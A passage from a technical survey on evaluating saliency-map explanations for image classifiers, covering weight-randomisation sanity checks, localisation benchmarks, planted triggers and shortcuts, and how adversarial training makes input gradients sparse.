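Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Their smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. Averaging made the gradient and SmoothGrad maps look much less sensitive to the weights, while guided backpropagation's result hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of that gap.

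Their efficient version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy

ξ = −Σ_i p_i log(p_i)

where p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy from the trained network's map to that of a fully random network. If the trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin and 10% in another, its entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map has half in each, its entropy is 0.69 and the score is about 1.13.

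This avoids SSIM's bias towards noise but ignores where the highlights are. If the trained network's map marks a dog and the random network's map marks an equally large patch of lawn with the same values, the score is 0 even though the maps highlight different parts of the image.

The efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original result. Completely random maps usually scored low, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP scored slightly lower. Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability, meaning how well their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. Each revised test was more reliable than the original in 12 of 16 settings, often by a slim margin. All the methods' maps changed somewhat when the weights did, so all the methods passed if any change counts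 as a pass.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, have since proposed a broader criterion based on the alignment between explanation and model. This is closer to what Binder and colleagues' argument requires, since it is equally suspicious for a map to change when the model hasn't changed and to stay the same when it has.

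### Results from 2026

Some methods that people use still fail the weight test when it is applied as a yes-or-no check. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised only the final classifying layer of an EfficientNet trained on brain scans, and compared the maps of 60 scans before and after. The table gives the absolute rank correlations, where lower values mean that the map depends more on that layer's trained weights.

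| Method | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 |

Eigen-CAM had to score 1 because it never uses the class score. LayerCAM's result is a more useful warning. LayerCAM weights each activation by its own derivative when that derivative is positive. Of the existing methods in the study, it most often placed its hottest point inside the tumour, but its maps hardly changed when the network could no longer classify anything.

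Grad-CAM++ also discards negative derivatives. Methods that do this can only add feature maps, so their heatmaps may stay close to a plain sum of the maps whatever the last layer contains. If that is the reason, versions of Score-CAM that apply a softmax over channels should have the same weakness, because all their weights are positive, and Wang and colleagues' pictures can't rule this out.

When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised deeper layers as well, the results varied more between random draws than between most of the methods. They therefore use the test to identify which methods depend on the classifier, but not to rank those methods.

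A saliency map that changes little when only the classifying layer is randomised may still depend on the trained model, because most of the trained layers are intact. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a crop-disease study, the correlation after randomising that layer was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad on 40 apple images. The study concludes that SmoothGrad "partly fails" and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. However, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to 0.32 once a further group of layers was randomised, so some of the earlier similarity may have come from features the network had learned.

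Studies also differ too much in procedure for their scores to be compared. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of VGG16 and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the same maps look more alike by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation.

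### When the map changes but the prediction doesn't

Randomisation tests check for maps that stay the same when they should change, but maps can also change when it seems they shouldn't. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows that two nearly identical images with the same predicted label can have very different maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network instead of the image. They fine-tuned VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with an extra penalty that pushed the maps away from their original form. The networks stayed about as accurate, but their gradient, Grad-CAM and LRP maps changed radically across the whole validation set.

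Heo and colleagues treat stability under fine-tuning that preserves accuracy as a criterion for a good saliency method. The objection is that fine-tuning changes the network, and a faithful map should reflect that change. Suppose two pixels a and b are equal in every image of a dataset. A network with the score 2a and another with the score 2b then make identical predictions on the dataset, so validation accuracy can't distinguish them. Their gradient maps are [2, 0] and [0, 2], and both are correct because the first network uses only a and the second only b.

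In other cases, the map is misleading. Suppose fine-tuning changes the score from 2a to 2a + 0.001·sin(10,000·b). At b = 0, the derivative with respect to b is 10, five times the derivative with respect to a. The gradient map now marks mainly b, even though changing b from 0 can move the score by at most 0.001.

A saliency map that changes sharply after a small change to the image is not necessarily unfaithful. For a classifier whose score is the larger of two pixel values, changing the image from (10, 9.99) to (10, 10.01) moves the whole gradient from the first pixel to the second, while the score rises by only 0.01. The gradient is correct both times, but a person who sees only one of the maps would wrongly conclude that the other pixel hardly matters. To check whether an unstable map is faithful, researchers can alter the newly highlighted region and the previously highlighted one, and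 compare the effects on the output.

Stability doesn't prove faithfulness either, because the output of an edge detector, which doesn't depend on the trained model, may be just as stable as a saliency map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) measure stability in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* by counting how many of a map's K most salient pixels stay in the top K after a small change to the image. They developed a version of SmoothGrad that gives the most salient pixels in each noisy copy a 1 and the others a 0, then averages the results. For this map they can calculate a minimum count that holds, with high probability, for every image change up to a given size.

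The dispute matters most when someone has a reason to disguise a model. A company could fine-tune a classifier so that its maps no longer show a shortcut, and an auditor who checked only the maps and the accuracy would miss it. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score explanations that doesn't rely on the model's sensitivity to changes. The paper uses this method to detect such "fairwashing", in which misleading explanations make an unfair model look fair.

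## Tests on images where the decisive region is known

A saliency map would be easy to grade if researchers already knew which region decided the classifier's output. They usually substitute a hand-drawn box or outline around the object. Some build the images, or even the network, to control which region matters.

### Localisation scores

The pointing game counts a hit when the pixel with the highest saliency lies inside the box, and reports the percentage of hits. Its energy-based form divides the saliency inside the box by the saliency of the whole map. Box overlap first discards every pixel below a threshold, such as half the map's maximum. It then divides the area the remaining pixels share with the box by the area the two cover together.

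Suppose a map has eight cells and the box contains the first three. The values are 10, 6 and 2 inside the box and 6, 1, 0, 0 and 0 outside it. The peak is inside, so the pointing game records a hit. The energy score is 18/25, or 72%. A threshold of 5 keeps two cells inside the box and one outside it, so the overlap is 2/4, or 50%.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues computed the energy score on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with a single box covering at most half the picture. The "Mask" method searches for a small region whose removal changes the prediction.

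| Method | Saliency inside the box |
|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 63.7% |
| Mask | 56.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 44.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 42.4% |
| Gradient | 41.3% |
| RISE | 36.3% |

A uniform map would get a score equal to the fraction of the image inside the box. Wang and colleagues don't report that fraction, so it's unclear how far each method scores above an uninformative map. RISE may come last partly because it gives even irrelevant pixels a positive value, which adds to the total outside the box.

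Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the energy score by the target's share of the image, a ratio they call lift. Grad-CAM put a median of 71.2% of its saliency inside the box on ordinary photographs, but only 3.4% inside the tumour on brain scans. The median lifts were 1.53 and 1.65. Grad-CAM therefore exceeded chance by about the same factor on both, and nearly all of the twentyfold difference came from the size of the targets. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) notes that such corrections are not standard in medical imaging.

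The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. On the same photographs, HiResCAM scored higher than Grad-CAM++ on lift (1.63 against 1.40) and on the pointing game (91.4% against 88.2%), but lower on box overlap (34.8% against 42.8%). The objects covered 44% of the picture on average, and a broad map fills a large box better than a compact one.

### When the classifier doesn't use the object

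All three scores assume that the classifier relies on what is inside the box. Domeniconi and colleagues give the example of X-rays in which every image of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. If the classifier learns to rely on the cross, a faithful map highlights the cross and gets zero on every localisation score, while an unfaithful map that highlights the tumour gets a perfect score.

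*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a real brain-tumour benchmark in which tumour type is predictable from information outside the tumour. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suspect a milder case of this in their own scans. Gliomas and meningiomas covered similar areas, but Grad-CAM's median lift was 1.30 for gliomas and 3.01 for meningiomas. Gliomas have blurred margins and swelling around them, so the network may have used tissue outside the outline, but the researchers didn't test this.

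Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, trained three kinds of convolutional network to tell malignant from benign lesions, then scored their saliency maps on 1,345 mammograms with a malignant lesion. Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many lesions do, and can hide them. Grad-CAM's peak fell on the lesion in 58% of mammograms of non-dense breasts and 44% of mammograms of dense breasts. A randomly placed peak would have fallen on the lesion slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap.

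To measure how much a network relied on the lesion, Jaheen filled the lesion in from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell. He then subtracted the average fall from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast, which partly corrects for the effect of filling in any patch. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, by 0.34 on the logit scale. Some of the maps that missed the lesion may therefore have correctly shown that the network relied on other regions, but the averages aren't enough to identify them.

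Much of the gap in hits came from differences in lesion type. Clusters of tiny calcium specks were more common in dense breasts (59% of lesions against 32%), and the maps located them less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for this and other differences reduced Grad-CAM's gap from 14.1 to 7.6 hits per 100 cancers, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The gap in reliance shrank less, from 0.34 to 0.24.

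### Images with an uninformative background

Removing all useful information from the background makes an outline more trustworthy. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, and the test scenes did not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they must have relied mainly on the shapes.

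When the shape alone determines the class, a highlight on the background is hard to defend, but a faithful map need not cover the whole shape. A network could recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then mark only that corner. Domeniconi and colleagues compare the map with the full shape, so their score would penalise it.

### Grids with disconnected cells

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control what can affect the output through the wiring of the network. They joined four ImageNet photographs into a 2-by-2 grid, using only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence on their own. For each class they measured how much of the map's positive saliency fell on the right photograph. A uniform map scores 25%. They tested VGG11 and ResNet18 in three settings:

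- **GridPG:** The four photographs show different classes, and the network processes the whole grid, so any photograph can affect any class.
- **DiFull:** The convolutional layers process each photograph separately, and each has its own classification head. No photograph can affect the score that another one's head computes.
- **DiPart:** The convolutional layers process the whole grid, but each head reads only the part of the feature maps above its own photograph. Neighbouring photographs can still have some effect through the receptive fields.

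GridPG has the same weakness as a bounding box, because parts of the image outside the target region can affect the class's logit. In one grid, two breeds of dog sat in opposite corners, and the second dog affected the logit for the first one's breed. A map that marked both dogs would have been faithful but scored lower. DiFull rules out this outside influence, much as the blind-band network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues did. Rao and colleagues also put the same class in two opposite corners of the DiFull grids, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class.

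The two settings produced nearly opposite rankings. On GridPG, maps of input gradients, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, were little better than chance, while Grad-CAM did well. On DiFull the gradient methods were almost perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph changes nothing. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM did worse here than on GridPG because they marked both copies of the repeated class. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, avoided this error. RISE did poorly in both settings, since a random mask that uncovers the right photograph usually uncovers parts of the others too.

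Both results come with caveats. A gradient map gets a perfect score on DiFull for any pattern of speckle within the correct photograph, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot judge attributions inside a cell. Grad-CAM's error depends on the separate heads. With ResNet18's usual pooling, both copies would contribute to the logit, and a faithful map would mark both.

Grad-CAM led on GridPG mostly because of the layer where researchers apply it. It normally starts from the last feature maps, so it has to explain only the classification head, while an input-gradient map has to explain the entire network. When Rao and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to the last feature maps, both scored about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM scored badly when they applied it to early layers.

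Blurring the finished maps also closed the gap. Suppose the correct photograph has saliency values of 5, −4, 5 and −4, and another photograph has 4, −5, 4 and −5. The positive values add up to 10 and 8, so the correct photograph gets only 56% of the positive saliency. Averaging within each photograph gives 0.5 and −0.5, so the correct photograph gets all of it. On VGG11, heavily blurred Integrated Gradients maps of the input beat Grad-CAM at its usual layer. Blurring did not help gradient × input on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues think this rescaling step scrambles the signs of the contributions.

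### Planted triggers

A trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor, is a feature that someone has trained a network to associate with a chosen label. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers in a ResNet50 by training it further on slightly altered ImageNet data. For each patch trigger, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 images and changed the image's label. The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels, about 8% of the image, and could appear anywhere in it.

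A smiley trigger made the network classify 95.8% of new images as "bullfrog", and a clownfish trigger made it classify 93.3% as "albatross". Two other triggers worked only on images of one class each. For example, a green star made the network classify 98.0% of wallet images as "orangutan".

Casper and colleagues then tested 16 saliency methods on this ResNet50 and on a VGG19 with the same triggers. For 100 images containing a patch, they computed the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 over the patch and 0 elsewhere. They used an edge detector as the baseline.

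Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other perturbation methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, but the rest, including Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. These are poor results for such a favourable test, in which the engineer already has images that contain the trigger.

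The measure is too harsh, however. A map that evenly marked one quarter of the patch and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the mask, although every marked pixel would be part of the trigger. A network may need only the smiley's eyes, and an engineer who saw them highlighted would probably guess the rest of the trigger. The mask is also incomplete for the green star, which changes the label only on wallets, so a faithful map should mark some of the wallet too.

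Occlusion hides one square of the image at a time, which suits it to finding a single compact patch, so its success may not carry over to other cues. Casper and colleagues warn that it struggles with very small features, very large features and sets of features.

### Planted shortcuts

Engineers more often need to find a shortcut that nobody planted or suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe such a case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. An engineer receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays but doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

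To recreate this situation, they added a cue to all the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and the tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds. They then added the cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

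For images that contained the tag, the table shows how closely four kinds of saliency map matched a picture of the tag alone, as measured by SSIM.

| Method | Hands: network uses tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
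| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether the network used it or ignored it, so a highlighted tag was little evidence that the network depended on it. For dog breeds, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it. Blank areas inflate SSIM in every column, so the difference between neighbouring columns is more informative than the size of the scores. With the blurred background, the maps gave no reliable sign of the shortcut, even on blurred images.

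An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of the two kinds of network on ordinary images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem, but the lower figures don't quite support this, because by their own rule of thumb, maps with such scores look only weakly alike.

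*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on this kind of comparison and concludes more hopefully that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. But an engineer with one suspect network has no shortcut-free version to compare it with. Two networks without shortcuts could also produce different maps, so a difference would not by itself indicate a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some were warned about possible shortcuts. They saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for named concepts, the most influential training images, or only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

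| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more cautious about the shortcut network but didn't lead them to reject it. Their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation. Warning them didn't change the median. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores, which require someone to name the suspected cue in advance, tended to reject the network. For saliency maps, the gap between known and unknown cues therefore appears in the comparisons of maps but not in these ratings.

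### Cues that stand out anyway

The false alarms raise the possibility that maps mark a planted cue because it is conspicuous. To test this, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 cat and dog photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell cats from dogs. The third had no watermark.

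The first group of networks used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common in both classes.

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test photographs and computed maps with Integrated Gradients and four other methods. In all three groups of networks, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance. Without the watermark, the same area received about average importance. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative during training explained only 2% to 3%.

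This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such maps to find shortcuts, but it doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, because a cue can influence the output without being informative. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test photographs had one (0.87 against 0.90), so the watermark evidently affected their scores. Clark and colleagues also point out that a good network may need to use an uninformative watermark to cancel its effect on the animal underneath.

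Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. They retrained the networks on pictures stored with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and accuracy barely changed, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did so in two of the three groups. Its baseline probably contributed. The baseline is an image of zeros, which is black in the usual encoding but white in the reversed one, so bright watermark pixels would be close to it and receive little attribution.

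### How far planted cues resemble natural evidence

A smiley or a hospital tag is compact, looks much the same every time and has an unusually strong link to one label. A network may recognise a husky from its fur, ears and snowy surroundings together, so no single outline would be the right answer. A method that finds the smiley could easily fail on the husky. Given Clark and colleagues' results, the method may also have found the smiley only because smileys stand out.

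Failures are more informative than successes in these tests. If the measure is fair and a method still can't mark an obvious patch that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it with subtler evidence. However, there is real doubt about whether the measure was fair to the weaker methods that Casper and colleagues tested.

More natural cues are difficult to plant. Casper and colleagues also trained their network to label any photograph containing a fork as "cicada", and planted three similar triggers. These triggers worked on only 31% to 43% of images. The saliency tests used only the patches, because an outline of the fork would often have marked the wrong region. Some natural cues can't be outlined. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can predict a person's sex and race from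 a brain scan, but clinicians generally can't identify the features involved, so a doctor might be unable to interpret even a faithful map of such a cue.

### Searching many maps

An engineer can also miss an obvious shortcut by looking at too few maps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that many maps will look sensible because their images lack the cue. If 5% of images contain it, someone who inspects 20 random maps has a 36% chance of missing the cue entirely, and with 60 maps the chance is still about 5%.

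SpRAy groups large numbers of saliency maps by similarity so that a person can inspect a few from each group. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), it has uncovered photographers' watermarks that influenced the detection of horses, but it works only for compact cues that appear in similar places. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead summarises saliency across a dataset by meaningful image regions. This can expose a shortcut that barely affects accuracy, if the segmentation software recognises the relevant region.

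A cluster of maps that all mark a watermark could still be a false alarm of the kind Clark and colleagues found. Researchers can check for this as Adebayo and colleagues did with their own networks, by adding the watermark to images that lack it and counting how many labels change.

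## Why adversarial training makes input gradients sparse

Researchers who want a cleaner saliency map can change the classifier instead of the saliency method. Adversarial training was developed to make classifiers harder to fool, but it also reduces the speckle in the input gradient and leaves most pixels with gradient values close to zero.

### Adversarial examples

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking image made by a small, carefully chosen change to a real one that causes a network to misclassify it. For example, two pictures of a panda can look identical to a person while the network classifies only one as a panda. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

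Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by altering each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. They argue that such tiny changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the values with positive weights by 0.007 and lowering the others by the same amount raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If the direction of each change is random, the score typically changes by only about 0.03. This fits an observation in the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) that changing a network's answer takes a great deal of random noise.

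The review distinguishes the smallest change that alters the label from the change that, within a fixed limit, most increases the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Adversarial training uses the second kind, and its limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, so one pixel can change a lot if the others barely change.

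### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces each image x, with label y, by its worst allowed version:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε ]

The inner maximum finds the alteration δ that hurts the current network most, and the outer minimum finds weights that do well in spite of it. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, approximate it with projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, one training step works as follows:

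1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, and move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move any pixel that is now more than 8 from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
5. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

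For example, a pixel with an original value of 100 might start at 105. If its derivative stays positive, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which step 3 reduces to 108, where it stays. Each weight update now needs eight backward passes instead of one.

This search can miss the worst alteration. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. That is good evidence, though not proof, that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better.

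Adversarial training makes a network more accurate on adversarially altered images but less accurate on unaltered ones. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports that a standard network correctly classified 92.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but none of the images altered within a budget of 8. An adversarially trained network correctly classified 79.6% of the unaltered images and 41.9% of the altered ones.

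### Gradients that trace the object

Tsipras and colleagues also plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The plots looked like noise for standard networks but followed edges and other visible features of the object for adversarially trained ones. The researchers did not process the gradients beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extremes.

They judged this by eye and called the experiments exploratory, so the finding is about how plausible the maps look. Their suggested reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which brings it closer to human vision. That may be part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why the gradient is small at most pixels. The reason is easier to see in a linear classifier.

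### The linear case

Let the score be w·x + b, the sum of each pixel times its weight plus a constant, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The classifier is right when the margin y(w·x + b) is positive. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y·Σ w_i δ_i. To lower it as much as possible, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε against its weight:

δ_i = −ε · y · sign(w_i)

Each pixel then lowers the margin by ε|w_i|, so the worst-case margin is

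y(w·x + b) − ε Σ|w_i|

Adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Putting weight on a pixel lowers this loss only if it adds more to the margin than the penalty subtracts.

Suppose an image has three pixels, and the average of y times the pixel value is 0.6 for the first, 0.15 for the second and 0.05 for the third. These averages measure how strongly each pixel indicates the label. The table compares three sets of weights when b = 0 and ε = 0.2.

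| Weights | Average margin | Penalty | Average worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The classifier that uses all three pixels has the largest margin on unaltered images, but under attack the largest margin belongs to the one that uses only the first pixel. The gradient of a linear score is its weights, so the gradient map changes from [1, 1, 1] to [1, 0, 0]. With ε = 0.1, the second pixel would be worth keeping because its 0.15 exceeds ε.

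Comparing averages ignores how much the margin varies between images. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a more careful version. If a pixel is independent of the others given the label, and its weight has the right sign, then the average change in the weight's size after one training step is at most a non-negative factor times (a − ε), where a is the pixel's strength. In the example, (a − ε) is −0.05 for the second pixel and −0.15 for the third, so both weights shrink on average. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and the theorem describes a single step rather than the finished classifier.

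Tsipras and colleagues saw the predicted cut-off in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. The reported sum of absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69, though the second figure may be a misprint, because the same table also lists 13.69 as an accuracy.

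Goodfellow and colleagues derived the penalty in 2014 and noticed that, unlike an ordinary penalty on the weights, it acts inside the loss, so it can fade once the classifier is confident. With the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), lowering a margin from 1 to 0 adds 0.38 to the loss, while lowering it from 10 to 9 adds only 0.00008.

The penalty also isn't always lower for the sparser map. If two pixels have the same value in every image, weights of 2 and 0 give the same margin and the same penalty as weights of 1 and 1. Weight decay, a common extra penalty on squared weights, is lower for the even split, since 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0². Photographs contain many neighbouring pixels that are nearly identical, so this could limit how sparse their maps become.

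### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

Sparsity alone would not make a gradient look like a dog. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, looked for a link between robustness and the resemblance of the gradient to the image. They define alignment as

|x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is the input gradient and ‖g‖ is its ℓ2 norm. For a given image, alignment is largest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

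For a linear classifier with no constant b, the input gradient g equals the weight vector w. The distance from an image x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which therefore equals |g·x| / ‖g‖, the alignment between the image and its gradient. So an image that needs a larger ℓ2 change to alter its label has a gradient more aligned with it by this measure.

This argument depends on measuring distance with the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the distance is |w·x| divided by the sum of absolute weights, and the best weights can be different. For an image with the pixel values 3, 4 and 0:

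| Weights | ℓ2 distance (equals alignment) | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 (a copy of the image) | 5 | 3.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 (one pixel) | 4 | 4 |

Robustness to ℓ2 changes favours a gradient that copies the image, while robustness to ℓ∞ changes favours a gradient that is nonzero at only one pixel. Resemblance to the image and sparsity are therefore separate effects, even in a linear classifier.

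The equality weakens in deep networks. It holds in a modified form if the network has only ReLU units and no constant terms, but real networks have constant terms, and their gradients vary with the input. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths. To make the networks robust, they penalized the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient, a method that differs from adversarial training but has a related effect. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the decision boundary on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

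Distance and alignment correlated strongly across individual MNIST digits but showed no visible correlation across individual ImageNet photographs, so a photograph that is hard to misclassify may have a gradient that looks nothing like it. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference between MNIST and ImageNet to how far each network is from linear, which is plausible, since their more robust ImageNet networks also behaved more linearly. The alignment result therefore describes averages over many photographs and can't be used to judge any one map.

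### From weights to gradients in deep networks

The sparsity argument extends to deep networks as an approximation. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, treat the loss as linear within a small budget. The attacker then moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and the worst-case loss is roughly

L(x) + ε Σ_i |∂L/∂x_i|

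The sum of absolute derivatives, or ℓ1 norm of the gradient, replaces the sum of absolute weights. The approximation error grows with ε² if the loss is smooth, a condition that ReLU networks don't strictly meet because they have kinks. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so its gradient highlights the same pixels as the gradient of that probability.

An ℓ2 limit leads to a penalty on the ℓ2 norm, which barely falls when a small entry is removed. For a gradient of [1, 0.1], reducing the second entry to zero lowers the ℓ1 norm by 0.1 but the ℓ2 norm by only 0.005. Training under an ℓ2 limit therefore does little to remove faint speckle. Gong and colleagues also derive a limit on whole blocks of pixels, and the matching penalty tends to set the gradient to zero across entire blocks.

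Chalasani and colleagues measured sparsity in deep networks with the Gini index, which is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. They compared Integrated Gradients maps from adversarially trained networks with maps from networks trained with an ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The table gives the gain in the index over a standard network and, in brackets, the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing.

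| Dataset | Adversarial training | Weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |

The gains are modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but much larger than those from the weight penalty. The two methods were nearly equal on two tabular datasets with logistic regression, whose gradient is proportional to its weights. In a deep network, sparse weights evidently don't produce sparse gradients, so a penalty has to act on the gradients directly.

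### The 2026 theorem

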